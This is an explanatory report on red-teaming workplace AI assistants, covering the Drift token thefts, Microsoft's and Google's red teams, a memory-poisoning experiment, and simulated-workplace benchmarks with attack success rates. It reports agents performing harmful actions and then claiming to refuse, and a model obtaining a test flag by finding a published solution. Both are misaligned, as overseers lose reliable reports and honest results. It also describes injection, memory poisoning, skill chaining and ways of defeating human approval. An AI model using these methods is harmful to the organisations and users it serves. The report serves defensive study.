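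Salesloft also said at first that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, after finding that the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but one email account was exposed this way. Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift on 28 August, and Salesloft took the whole chatbot offline from 5 to 16 September.

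Cutting off access was difficult partly because several parties held different kinds of credentials. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers had to replace some other keys themselves in each connected product. An organisation that had lost track of its connections could therefore have left one open.

Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security. It deliberately kept its Drift token active to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and planned to retire the token at the end of August. Earlier that month, the attackers used it to take customer details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler's precaution was understandable, but suspending the token would have served the same purpose with less risk.

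Okta, in contrast, had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a list of approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta sells identity products and has an interest in that conclusion, but the failed attempts in its logs are good evidence that the restriction worked. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up such lists is slow manual work that requires help from suppliers. The restriction would also be much weaker against an attacker who could send requests from the supplier's own servers.

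A stronger method ties a token to the program that received it. To use the token, the program has to prove that it holds a separate cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without that key. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends this method, though both companies' software has to support it.

Thieves used similar methods against customers of another supplier, Gainsight, from late October 2025. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company disabled a connection from a third supplier, Klue, in June 2026 after detecting unusual activity. Because criminals have repeatedly targeted this kind of access, a stolen supplier token is a stronger choice of scenario than many cleverer attacks.

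### Least privilege and mapping an agent's access

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. ServiceNow's example agent plainly broke this rule, because few tasks require permission to create records in every table. Drift is harder to judge, because a sales chatbot needs some contact details but probably did not need the text of every support case. The email thefts show how narrower access can limit the damage. Larsen and colleagues report that the attackers could reach only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same company.

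An organisation has to know what access it has granted before it can apply the rule. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) recommends listing the non-human identities, checking what each can actually do, and following that access from one system to the next. Van Tuyl is a vice president at SpecterOps, which sells attack tests.

For the clerk's assistant, defenders could draw the map in four steps:

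1. List every account, token and key that the assistant uses, with the person responsible for each. Include connections that nobody uses any more.
2. Record what each one can read, change or start. Test a few of these permissions, because the settings may not match what the software allows.
3. Look for anything within reach that gives further access, such as a password in a document or a more powerful agent. Add that access to the map and repeat the step.
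4. Mark who can revoke each connection, and how quickly.

The third step matters most in these cases. A list of Drift's permissions would have shown that it could read support cases, but not that the cases contained working keys to other systems. In ServiceNow, administrators generally believed an agent had to be made available in a chat before anyone could run it outside testing, but Costello found that it only had to be active. A map based on the official settings would probably have left out both connections.

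The map will also soon be out of date, since staff keep adding tools and sharing files. It's better to maintain a rough map of the most powerful accounts than to spend months on a complete one.

A scenario-led test can begin with the token already stolen. The control team would create a test connection with the same permissions as a real one and give its token to the red team as a leg-up. The flag could be a dummy password in a fictitious support case. The exercise would show whether the system refused the token from an unfamiliar address, whether anyone noticed a bulk export, and how long staff took to find and revoke the connection.

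According to Cloudflare's timeline, the export took three minutes, too fast for almost any security desk to stop. But the attackers had first logged in more than four days earlier, so an alert then would have left plenty of time to respond.

### The dispute over whether these risks are new

Van Tuyl argues that tests of companies' AI systems mostly find old mistakes, because companies connect a chatbot to everything to make it useful and neglect access rules they already know. On this view, AI makes the mistakes more damaging because a single system now has access to so many others. Van Tuyl cites Drift as an example. AppOmni draws a similar first conclusion from BodySnatcher, that agents amplify "the impact of traditional security flaws".

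The opposing view is that prompt-driven attacks are a new class and need their own defences. David C's point that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection supports at least the claim that these attacks are a new class. EchoLeak also supports it, because a review of the employee's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the best available defence against a new problem can be an old one. Van Tuyl accepts that prompt injection is new, compares it to manipulating a person, and notes that the same attempt can succeed once and fail the next time. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, which is also Van Tuyl's main remedy.

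The three cases differ more in how much risk would remain after an organisation fixed its access controls. For ServiceNow and Drift, probably little would remain, at least along the paths that Costello and the thieves used. More would remain for EchoLeak, because some useful work, such as checking a supplier's email against the contract, requires the assistant to read outside and confidential text together.

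Van Tuyl's "mostly" is based on experience with clients, and the article gives no count of findings. Testers also tend to find the kind of problem they look for first, whether it involves identity or prompts. Testing companies could help by publishing their findings sorted by the fix that would have stopped each attack. Judging by the cases here, Van Tuyl is right about where most organisations should start. But fixing access is not enough, because the clerk's assistant could have exactly the access it needs and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

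### Who should be on the test team

If most of the risk comes from access, the most valuable tester is someone who understands logins, tokens and the particular business software. Costello found BodySnatcher by knowing how ServiceNow passes messages between its chatbot and its agents. Someone skilled only at writing persuasive prompts would probably have missed it.

If prompt-driven attacks are a separate class, the team also needs someone who understands how models process text. This person would vary the wording of an attack, repeat each attempt, and report an attack success rate instead of a single success. Van Tuyl also recommends much of this, including careful records of inputs, outputs and the conditions in which an attack worked.

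Most tests of a workplace assistant need both a prompt specialist and an identity specialist, and the two should work on the same attack path. Otherwise the prompt specialist may show that the model obeys a planted instruction without learning what that instruction could reach, while the identity specialist may assume that the model will refuse it. The European rules for bank tests require a manager and at least two other testers, which leaves room for one of each. An organisation that can afford only one specialist should choose the identity specialist if it has never mapped what its assistant can access. If it has already restricted that access but still lets the assistant read messages from strangers, it would learn more from the prompt specialist.

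The control team should also include someone who knows which supplier can revoke each token and has the authority to request revocation at any hour, in case an unauthorised person obtains the red team's test token.

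## Red teams inside Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google have permanent teams of AI specialists and general security specialists that attack the companies' own products. These teams can read designs and code that outside researchers, such as those who found EchoLeak, have to guess at. The public sees only part of their work, because the companies choose what to publish.

### How Microsoft describes a finding

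Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations, which had covered over 100 models and applications by October 2024. The team describes each finding under five headings, shown here with two of its cases.

| Heading | What it records | A video-processing service | A chatbot |
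|---|---|---|---|
| System | The product under test | An AI application that accepts uploaded videos | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | An attacker | A user in distress |
| Techniques | What the testers did, labelled from ATT&CK or ATLAS where possible | Scanned the service and uploaded a malicious file | Held long conversations in the user's role |
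| Weakness | What made the failure possible | An outdated component that could send requests to internal systems | Poor safety training |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Access to internal resources and greater privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

The actor can be an ordinary user without hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident than when someone works hard to extract it.

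The team plans in the reverse order of the table, starting with a possible impact and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. Bank testers do much the same when they choose a flag first. But none of the five headings is an obvious place to record whether a defender noticed the attack. The weaknesses in all five published case studies are also in a model or in software, not in a human procedure such as the finance desk's missing phone call.

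### Where old flaws meet new ones

The video service is the only one of the five case studies that concerns an ordinary software flaw. The flaw did not involve the model, so testers who only wrote prompts would have missed it. Microsoft updated the faulty component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is probably the more valuable fix, because it would also limit the damage from future flaws in that component.

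Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, in a single sentence, another operation that combined old and new weaknesses. The model revealed which internal functions the application had. Content from outside then led it to write a program that used them, and running the program leaked private user data. The system had failed to keep its inner workings private, to separate outside content from instructions, and to restrict what model-written code could do. Restricting that code might have stopped the leak even if the model had obeyed every planted instruction.

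Scenario-led tests look for this kind of attack path, so it's a pity that the paper omits the product's name, the number of attempts and the repair. The other four case studies concern the words or images a model produces, although Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that attacks on whole systems often work best.

They also found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematical methods that calculate the most effective change to a model's input. Those methods need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Much like David C, they advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information in its input.

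### Automation and human judgement

Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, an open-source tool their team developed to generate variations of a prompt, run attacks and score the answers. It lets them try far more attacks than they could by hand and estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT could also help criminals, because it can attack a model automatically.

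People still choose which risks matter, design the attacks on whole systems and check the scoring. A language model can recognise hate speech fairly well but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine or cybersecurity, so the team consults experts. Microsoft also tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but this may not hold for languages with less training data.

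For an office assistant, scoring may be the easier part to automate, because software can check whether a supplier's bank details changed and no one has to judge the tone of an answer. It's harder to automate finding out that the finance desk acts on tickets without phoning the supplier.

### False content in an email assistant's memory

In April 2025 the team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, which describes 27 ways AI agents can fail and includes an experiment on an assistant with memory. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the team drew on its own tests, consulted other groups in the company and interviewed outside developers.

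The researchers built a test assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could reply to an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it decided what to remember and when to consult its memory. The first email it received contained a false standing instruction to copy certain correspondence to an outsider. The researchers then sent it 30 harmless emails. Ten of them, all about the company's internal code, needed a reply.

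The attack succeeded in four of those ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without searching its memory. When the researchers changed the developer's instructions so that the assistant searched its memory before every reply, the success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

A developer might well add the same instruction to make an assistant more useful. Organisations should therefore repeat their tests after changing an assistant's instructions, even if the model and tools stay the same.

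Four successes in only ten emails are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and Bryan and colleagues do not say how many attempts the "more than 80%" figure is based on. The increase is still believable because they could see why the first attempts had failed, and the change removed that obstacle. The result is weaker evidence about today's products because the researchers used an older model in a test system with no defenders.

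Bryan and colleagues propose two fixes:

- Someone or something outside the assistant must authenticate or validate every change to its memory.
- Software must check that a stored memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it.

Microsoft's announcement adds that developers can limit which parts of a system can access the memory and control the format of what it stores. The whitepaper reports no tests of any of these measures. Validating every change looks stronger, if the validator is not another model reading the same text. However, it would interrupt users whenever the assistant learned something, and they might approve changes carelessly, as with Google's confirmations. Checking memories when they are used requires recognising a hostile instruction that looks like ordinary business, which Microsoft's classifiers failed to do against EchoLeak. A simpler control, such as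 requiring approval before the assistant sends internal correspondence to a new outside address, might have stopped this particular leak.

Deleting the original email would not have ended the attack, because the instruction was already in the assistant's memory. Microsoft warns in a later post that an assistant treats such stored instructions as the user's own preferences. A test of the blue team's response should therefore check whether the team finds and removes the stored instruction as well as the email.

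### What Microsoft added in 2026

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of testing agents in real use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, including tampered plug-ins, agents that misrepresent their permissions to other agents, and instructions hidden in the on-screen content an agent processes.

The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, they needed no human action after somebody had started the agent. Microsoft now recommends basing approval requests on the actions the software is about to take, because an agent's own description may mislead. It also advises stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, and an alert when an agent asks for approval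 unusually often.

In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first got the agent to reveal its tools or approval rules, often just by asking. Brodt and colleagues had found such reconnaissance in only one of 36 public cases. Microsoft's experience suggests that the public cases may understate the importance of reconnaissance, perhaps because researchers who attack a well-known product can learn how it works in other ways.

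Microsoft reports these failures at "high" or "very high" frequency but does not give the number of tests or attempts, so it is hard to judge how common any of them are. It also says the year's findings disproved some of its earlier predictions, but not which. Knowing which would help other testers, who may still be spending time on them.

A month earlier, Microsoft had released RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's finding into a test engineers can run whenever they change a product. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that lessons from red teaming "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports". RAMPART checks what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what changed as a result. A companion tool, Clarity, questions engineers about a design before they build it, because Microsoft traces its most expensive safety failures to early decisions that nobody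 challenged. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that the company used both tools internally before releasing them.

RAMPART can also repeat a test and require safe behaviour in a minimum share of runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold would be far too lenient for an assistant that can change payment details. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the attacks they tried.

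### Google's rules and its two red teams

Google has an AI Red Team alongside its general red team. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), some attacks on AI require access to an internal system, so the general team may first break in and move through the network to get the AI specialists into position. The AI team also uses Google's intelligence on real attackers and new research from Google DeepMind to decide which attacks are practical. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, compares attacks on AI to social engineering, because the tester tries to persuade a model instead of exploiting a bug that behaves the same way every time.

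Under this arrangement, both kinds of specialist work on the same attack path. This matters because, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act.

Google's rules of engagement limit its red team to systems, services and devices that Alphabet, its parent company, fully owns and manages. Testers may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. They may not touch real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would expose it, so they create synthetic accounts to attack. They must also keep a detailed log. The log protects the testers, lets the blue team distinguish them from real attackers, and later shows which of their actions the blue team missed.

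The ownership rule is sensible, since Google can't consent to an attack on somebody else's computers. But it excludes suppliers' systems, and the thieves in the Drift case stole their tokens from a supplier. Google could still start a test by assuming that a supplier's token has already been stolen, but Fabian and Rosenblatt do not say whether it does. They also give no figures or examples of completed exercises, so their article is useful for planning a test but is little help in judging how secure Google's products are.

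### The advantages and limits of testing yourself

An internal red team can read a product's code and test it before launch, as Microsoft's team does, although Microsoft notes that the product is largely built by then. The team can also retest the product after each change. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models this way before release. Repairs can be quick because the red team and the engineers work for the same company, though neither Microsoft nor Google has published how long repairs take. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

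Even a well-resourced internal team does not find every flaw in time. Microsoft's AI Red Team had existed for about seven years when outsiders reported EchoLeak, and outsiders also found the calendar attacks on Gemini. These cases don't show that internal testing works badly, because the public may never hear about flaws that internal teams find before release. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a success rate without knowing how many flaws the teams found and how many they missed.

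Secrecy can also harm other companies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw that let attackers extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, which gives money to 18 university labs on six continents and recruits outside specialists to join some of its tests. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that no single internal team can fully replicate the local and technical knowledge that some tests require. The gifts have no conditions, which helps to protect the labs' independence. They also seem fairly small. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily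 Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

Microsoft's announcement of the alliance does not give the labs a right to inspect its products or publish its red team's findings, so the alliance is not an audit. The agreements described in Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) come closer to an outside check, because US and UK government institutes take part in testing Microsoft's most advanced models. But those tests focus on national security and large-scale threats to the public, so they may not reveal whether an office assistant will leak a contract.

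### Whether "AI red teaming" is too vague

In the best-known criticism of the field, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, along with the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to do it or what counts as success. Some testers who were short of time repeated attacks they already knew would work. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all.

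Governments still relied on the term. A US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing for flaws, often in cooperation with the developer. Feffer and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look or what they must report. They conclude that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". They accept that companies may test effectively in private, but private tests give little assurance to customers who cannot see them.

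Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance if a company has no process for turning findings into repairs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the field has no coherent theoretical foundation, although testers generally try to cover every way a system could cause harm. It proposes public testing by third parties as a remedy.

Sinha and colleagues suggest treating AI red teaming as a branch of ordinary security testing, which already has threat models, rules of engagement and procedures for reporting flaws. Three of them also worked on the 2024 criticism, so the proposal is less an independent defence of AI red teaming than an attempt by some of its critics to fix it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers described the planning stage before a test, and none of the cybersecurity papers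 described an attack on an AI component. Papers may leave out routine planning, though, and Google's rules show that at least one AI team takes it seriously.

Sinha and colleagues argue that security testing suits AI because attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or a login. The opposing view is that AI differs too much from other software for the structure of security testing to fit it. Sinha and colleagues are surely right about workplace assistants, given how the ServiceNow and Drift attacks worked. Their argument is weaker for Microsoft's case of a distressed chatbot user, because it has no attacker and the testers need advice from psychologists more than a map of the network. "AI red teaming" currently covers both kinds of testing, which is a good reason to use a narrower term for each.

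Bullwinkel and colleagues also respond to doubts about red teaming. They argue that it differs from benchmarking because testers look for harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, and that no amount of testing can guarantee safety. This defence is fair, but it supports the critics' point that a company's claim to have "red-teamed" a product provides little assurance by itself.

Publishing more numbers would help only if readers could compare them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless. They all work at Microsoft, so some of the most useful criticism comes from inside one of the companies. They argue that a fair comparison requires rates that describe comparable things and tests that measure those things accurately. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working each time.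 A team that counts single attempts will report 10%, while a team that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, although the product is equally safe.

Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone planning or reporting a test. The questions cover which version the testers examined, what threat they had in mind, what resources they had, how they defined success and who is responsible for repairs. Microsoft answered several of these well for its memory experiment, but very few in its 2026 summary of a year's findings. The accounts clerk's employer could put the same questions to a supplier before buying an assistant, and also ask how many attempts the testers made and whether the defenders noticed any of them. A supplier may have good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but publishing the number of attempts would help attackers very little.

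## Measuring attack paths in simulated workplaces

Microsoft's memory-poisoning result was based on only ten emails. Measuring the success rate more precisely takes hundreds of attempts, and few companies would let testers send that many hostile messages through a live payment system. Researchers therefore build copies of email, payment, ticketing and customer-record systems, fill them with invented data, and attack AI agents inside them.

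### Judging an attack by what changed

A fraudulent payment in a copied system moves no real money. After each attempt, researchers can restore the copy to its starting state and try again, or test a different agent on the same inbox.

In a simulated workplace, testers can also check the result of an attack directly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker wants an agent to send $2,500 to an outside account. Afterwards, a short program inspects the simulated payment service and counts the attack as a success only if the money went to the attacker, the amount was right and the payment was complete. The program ignores the agent's own description of what it did.

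An agent's final reply can be badly misleading. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it afterwards. A tester who read only the final reply would record a successful defence even if the agent had already transferred money.

Some testing tools can't make this check on their own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) points out that Microsoft's PyRIT does not itself model an agent's permissions or run the agent's tools. PyRIT scores what the model writes, so testers need another way to find out whether a supplier's record changed.

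Success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents that read web pages, with up to 64 attempts at each task. Attacks meant only to distort the answer of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks, while attacks meant to change something in an application succeeded on 8%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. The accounts clerk's employer would want both numbers, because a false summary can mislead the clerk, while a changed bank account can lose the employer money straight away.

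Checking the final state doesn't show whether an agent got there by a route nobody intended. In one security evaluation, NIST found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had obtained a flag by looking up a published solution online. Testers still have to read the record of the run to tell which control failed.

### Three studies and their success rates

Two other studies used smaller sets of copied systems. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested agents that work across common office services. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office tasks, and measured both whether each attack succeeded and how far it got.

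| | Chen and colleagues, May | Dingeto and Leeney, June | Zhu and Yang, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied systems | More than 50, in 14 fields, including email, payments, customer records and medicine | 24 office services, including email, chat, ticketing and staff records | Four settings: general office work, workplace chat, travel and banking |
| What they tested | Eight combinations of a model and agent software | Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B |
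| Attack scenarios | 1,998 with an honest user and 1,878 with a malicious one | 215, plus 50 that cross from one service to another | 141, kept separate from those used to develop the attacks |
| Definition of success | A program finds the whole goal achieved in the system | A language model reads the record of the run and finds full or partial success | The agent completes the attacker's goal in the simulated system |
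| Tries per scenario | One, with an attack prepared on another agent | Up to five, rewritten after each failure | One |
| Attack success rate | 17.7% to 55.7% with an honest user | 32.1% to 81.4% | 41.8% |

The last row does not show that the office services in the second study are the most dangerous, because attackers in that study had up to five tries and partial successes counted. Dingeto and Leeney also kept only scenarios in which an attack had already worked, at least partly, against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They accept that their rates are therefore upper bounds and rely on the order of the models instead. But the selection also affects the order, because it favours scenarios that suit attacks on Haiku. This may explain some of the 47-point gap between Haiku (79.5%) and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 (32.1%).

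Using a language model as judge seems to have been a smaller problem. In 92% of 178 attempts, a second model from a different company agreed with the first about whether any harm had occurred. When they disagreed, the second had usually flagged harm that the first had missed.

Chen and colleagues refined their attacks in up to ten rounds on an agent running GPT-5.1, then replayed them against the other agents. Their figures therefore show how well attacks transfer from one agent to another, and an attacker who practised on the actual target would probably do better. When the user was honest and the attacker was an outsider, Google's agent software running Gemini 3 Pro did worst, at 55.7%. OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 did better against outside attackers than Anthropic's Claude Code (17.7% compared with 25.2%), and Claude Code came first only when the user was the attacker (26.9%). The paper nevertheless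 names Claude Code as the most robust agent against both kinds of attacker.

Zhu and Yang's 41.8% attack success rate gives equal weight to four settings, although some had far more test scenarios than others. Attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time in workplace chat, which had 16 scenarios, and 16.9% of the time in general office work, which had 82. Weighting every scenario equally would give about 29%. Their method still beat the best rival they tested, which reached 34.9% when the four settings were weighted equally.

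A low attack success rate may also mean that an agent does its job badly. The smallest model Zhu and Yang tested fell for 0.1% of attacks, but completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. In the larger study by Chen and colleagues, an agent running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had one of the lower success rates for outside attacks, 28.5%, but finished only 36.2% of its ordinary work, while the other seven agents each finished at least 78%. Buyers need to see both attack success and task completion rates, because an agent that can't follow a procedure will fail at an attacker's task as well as its user's.

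### What the defences cost

Chen and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in two kinds of agent software, though they did not test an add-on defence. Moving the model from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of outside attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%. Its completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%, and Chen and colleagues present the change as an improvement with little loss of usefulness.

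The results varied more between settings than the averages suggest. In the workflow setting, which covers email, calendars and documents, attack success fell from 63.1% to 26.1%, but ordinary task completion also fell, from 76.4% to 61.0%. Attack success barely changed in legal work and rose by one percentage point in medical work. For a company choosing software for a clerk's assistant, the workflow figures are the relevant ones, and there both the security gain and the loss in task completion were much larger.

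Dingeto and Leeney built a small classifier that reads whatever a tool returns before the agent sees it. On scenarios where an attack had already worked, it cut the attack success rate from 86–88% to about 11% for three models. It raised no false alarms on 110 ordinary tool responses. The paper refers readers to a table for how many tasks the agents still completed with the classifier running, but the table doesn't include those figures.

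Zero false alarms in 110 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% per response. If an agent reads ten responses during a task, and false alarms are independent, that rate would disrupt 24% of tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) warns that a defence can perform very well on individual steps, with fewer than 5% false alarms, and still ruin long tasks because a single refusal ends the whole run.

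Zhu and Yang did measure ordinary task completion, although only in the absence of attacks:

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| A detector for planted instructions | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard, the researchers' own defence | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The detector stopped most attacks and also nearly half of the useful work. TrajGuard did far better by examining both the text that tools return and each action the agent proposes, with examples of earlier attacks for comparison. It relies on a second language model about twice the size of the agent it protects, which would add to the running cost. When it blocks something, it ends the run. An attacker who can no longer steal anything could therefore still stop the clerk's work by sending a suspicious email every morning. (The paper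 also gives the unprotected agent's completion rate as 30.8% in another experiment, without explaining the difference.)

These tests of the classifier and TrajGuard did not include an attacker who had studied the defence and tried to get around it. Zhu and Yang leave that to future work. Dingeto and Leeney replayed the same attack text with the classifier switched on, which allows a clean comparison but makes the test rather easy. When other companies' models wrote the attacks, the classifier's detection rate fell from 99% to between 85% and 90%.

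A precise request may be the simplest protection in the three studies. Dingeto and Leeney included two types of attack that tried to push an agent beyond an explicit limit, such as an instruction to update one field and nothing else. These succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model. The main risk came from vague requests, which leave the agent to work out who should receive a message or what it should contain.

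### Whether longer attacks do better

Scenario-led testing assumes that small weaknesses become more serious in combination. The three main studies only partly show whether attacks with several steps or entry points work better than simpler ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that combining entry points makes attacks more effective. Their best example is GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's software, where attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 50.1% of the time and attacks that also planted text in the surrounding systems succeeded 65.6% of the time. The combined attacks succeeded more often against six of the eight agents, but for two of those six the increase was less than two percentage points. They did much worse against the other two agents. The groups of attacks also had different goals, so some of the differences may reflect easier or harder tasks.

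Dingeto and Leeney ran their 50 cross-service scenarios only on Haiku, and the attack succeeded in 34 of them (68%). That is lower than Haiku's 79.5% on the main set, but the attacker had three tries instead of five and the scenarios were different. Zhu and Yang allowed only one entry point, although many of their attacks needed several actions.

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) provides a better comparison. It tested attacks on agents through skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a task. On GPT-5.4, an attack spread over a chain of skills succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for a version merged into one workflow and 3.5% for a direct injection. Asking the agent to check its working files against the user's original request reduced the chain's success rate to 59.1%. This is strong evidence that splitting up an attack can make it more likely to succeed,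 at least for this kind of attack and this model.

Zhu and Yang's progress score can help find the weak points in a long attack. They list the tool actions needed to reach the attacker's goal, then count how many the agent takes in the right order. In one failed attack, the agent took five of the six actions, reading the messages in four chat channels but failing to post them outside the company. An ordinary success rate would count this attack as zero, though it plainly deserves investigation.

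The score can also overstate danger, because reading messages is part of many harmless tasks. The simplest attack in the study never succeeded in workplace chat, yet it averaged 24% progress. Some of that progress may have come from the agent doing what its user asked.

### The arithmetic of a four-step attack

Suppose that a fraudster wants the clerk's employer to pay a false supplier, and that four things must happen. The numbers are invented.

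| Step | Chance, if the attack has got this far | Share of all attempts that stop here |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the fraudster's email | 90% | 10% |
| The model follows the planted instruction | 50% | 45% |
| The ticketing system accepts the resulting ticket | 60% | 18% |
| The finance desk changes the supplier's record without telephoning | 80% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216, so 21.6% of attempts succeed. But a fraudster can send more than one email. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.784¹⁰, or about 9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91%.

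If the employer halves the attacker's chance of success at one step, for instance by getting the finance desk to telephone more often, success per attempt falls to 10.8%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about 68%. Halving the chance at any other step would give the same result in this calculation, so the employer may as well choose the cheapest. To bring the ten-attempt figure below 10%, it would have to cut success per attempt to about 1%.

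Limiting the number of attempts can reduce the risk more than that one repair. If the employer left all four steps alone but stopped the fraudster after three attempts, the fraudster would have about a 52% chance of succeeding. Adding the repair would lower that to 29%. A limit on messages from one address is easy to evade, so the limit should also apply to something the fraudster can't easily multiply, such as changes to a particular supplier's record.

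Detection works in a similar way because most attempts fail, and a failure can leave evidence. If the security desk noticed half of the failed attempts and shut the fraudster out each time, the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 91% to about 36%. In this example, 45% of all attempts stop at the second step, where the model reads the instruction and ignores it. Many companies would have no record of this. An alert at that step would give defenders far more warnings than one at the finance desk.

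### Why repeated attempts are rarely independent

The 91% figure is correct only if every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that is often not the case. Suppose the 21.6% is an average over two equally common kinds of company, one where the attack never works and one where it works 43.2% of the time. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed at about half of the companies, because repeating the attack doesn't help at the first kind.

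Real results fall both above and below the simple calculation. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test of five harmful tasks, each tried 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 attempts on that model. The last column of the table shows the results expected if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

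| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Five harmful tasks (NIST) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Same text replayed (Dingeto and Leeney) | 55.2% | 68.8% after 3 | 91% |
| Text rewritten after each failure (Dingeto and Leeney) | 55.2% | 77.1% after 3 | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.05% | 30.7% after up to 64 | 73% |
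| GPT-5.5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.49% | 65.2% after up to 64 | 27% |

Most of the results are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, probably because some tasks are nearly impossible for the attacker, so further attempts at them rarely help. The GPT-5.5 result is much higher. The attacker revised the text after each failure, so later attempts had a better chance than the first. Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise while preparing their attacks on customer-record systems, from about 37% success in the first round to over 85% within three rounds.

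Treating attempts as independent is sometimes a fair approximation. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on one very small model were close to independent. The paper estimated a 99.6% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, or 93.6% if the attacker sent the same text each time.

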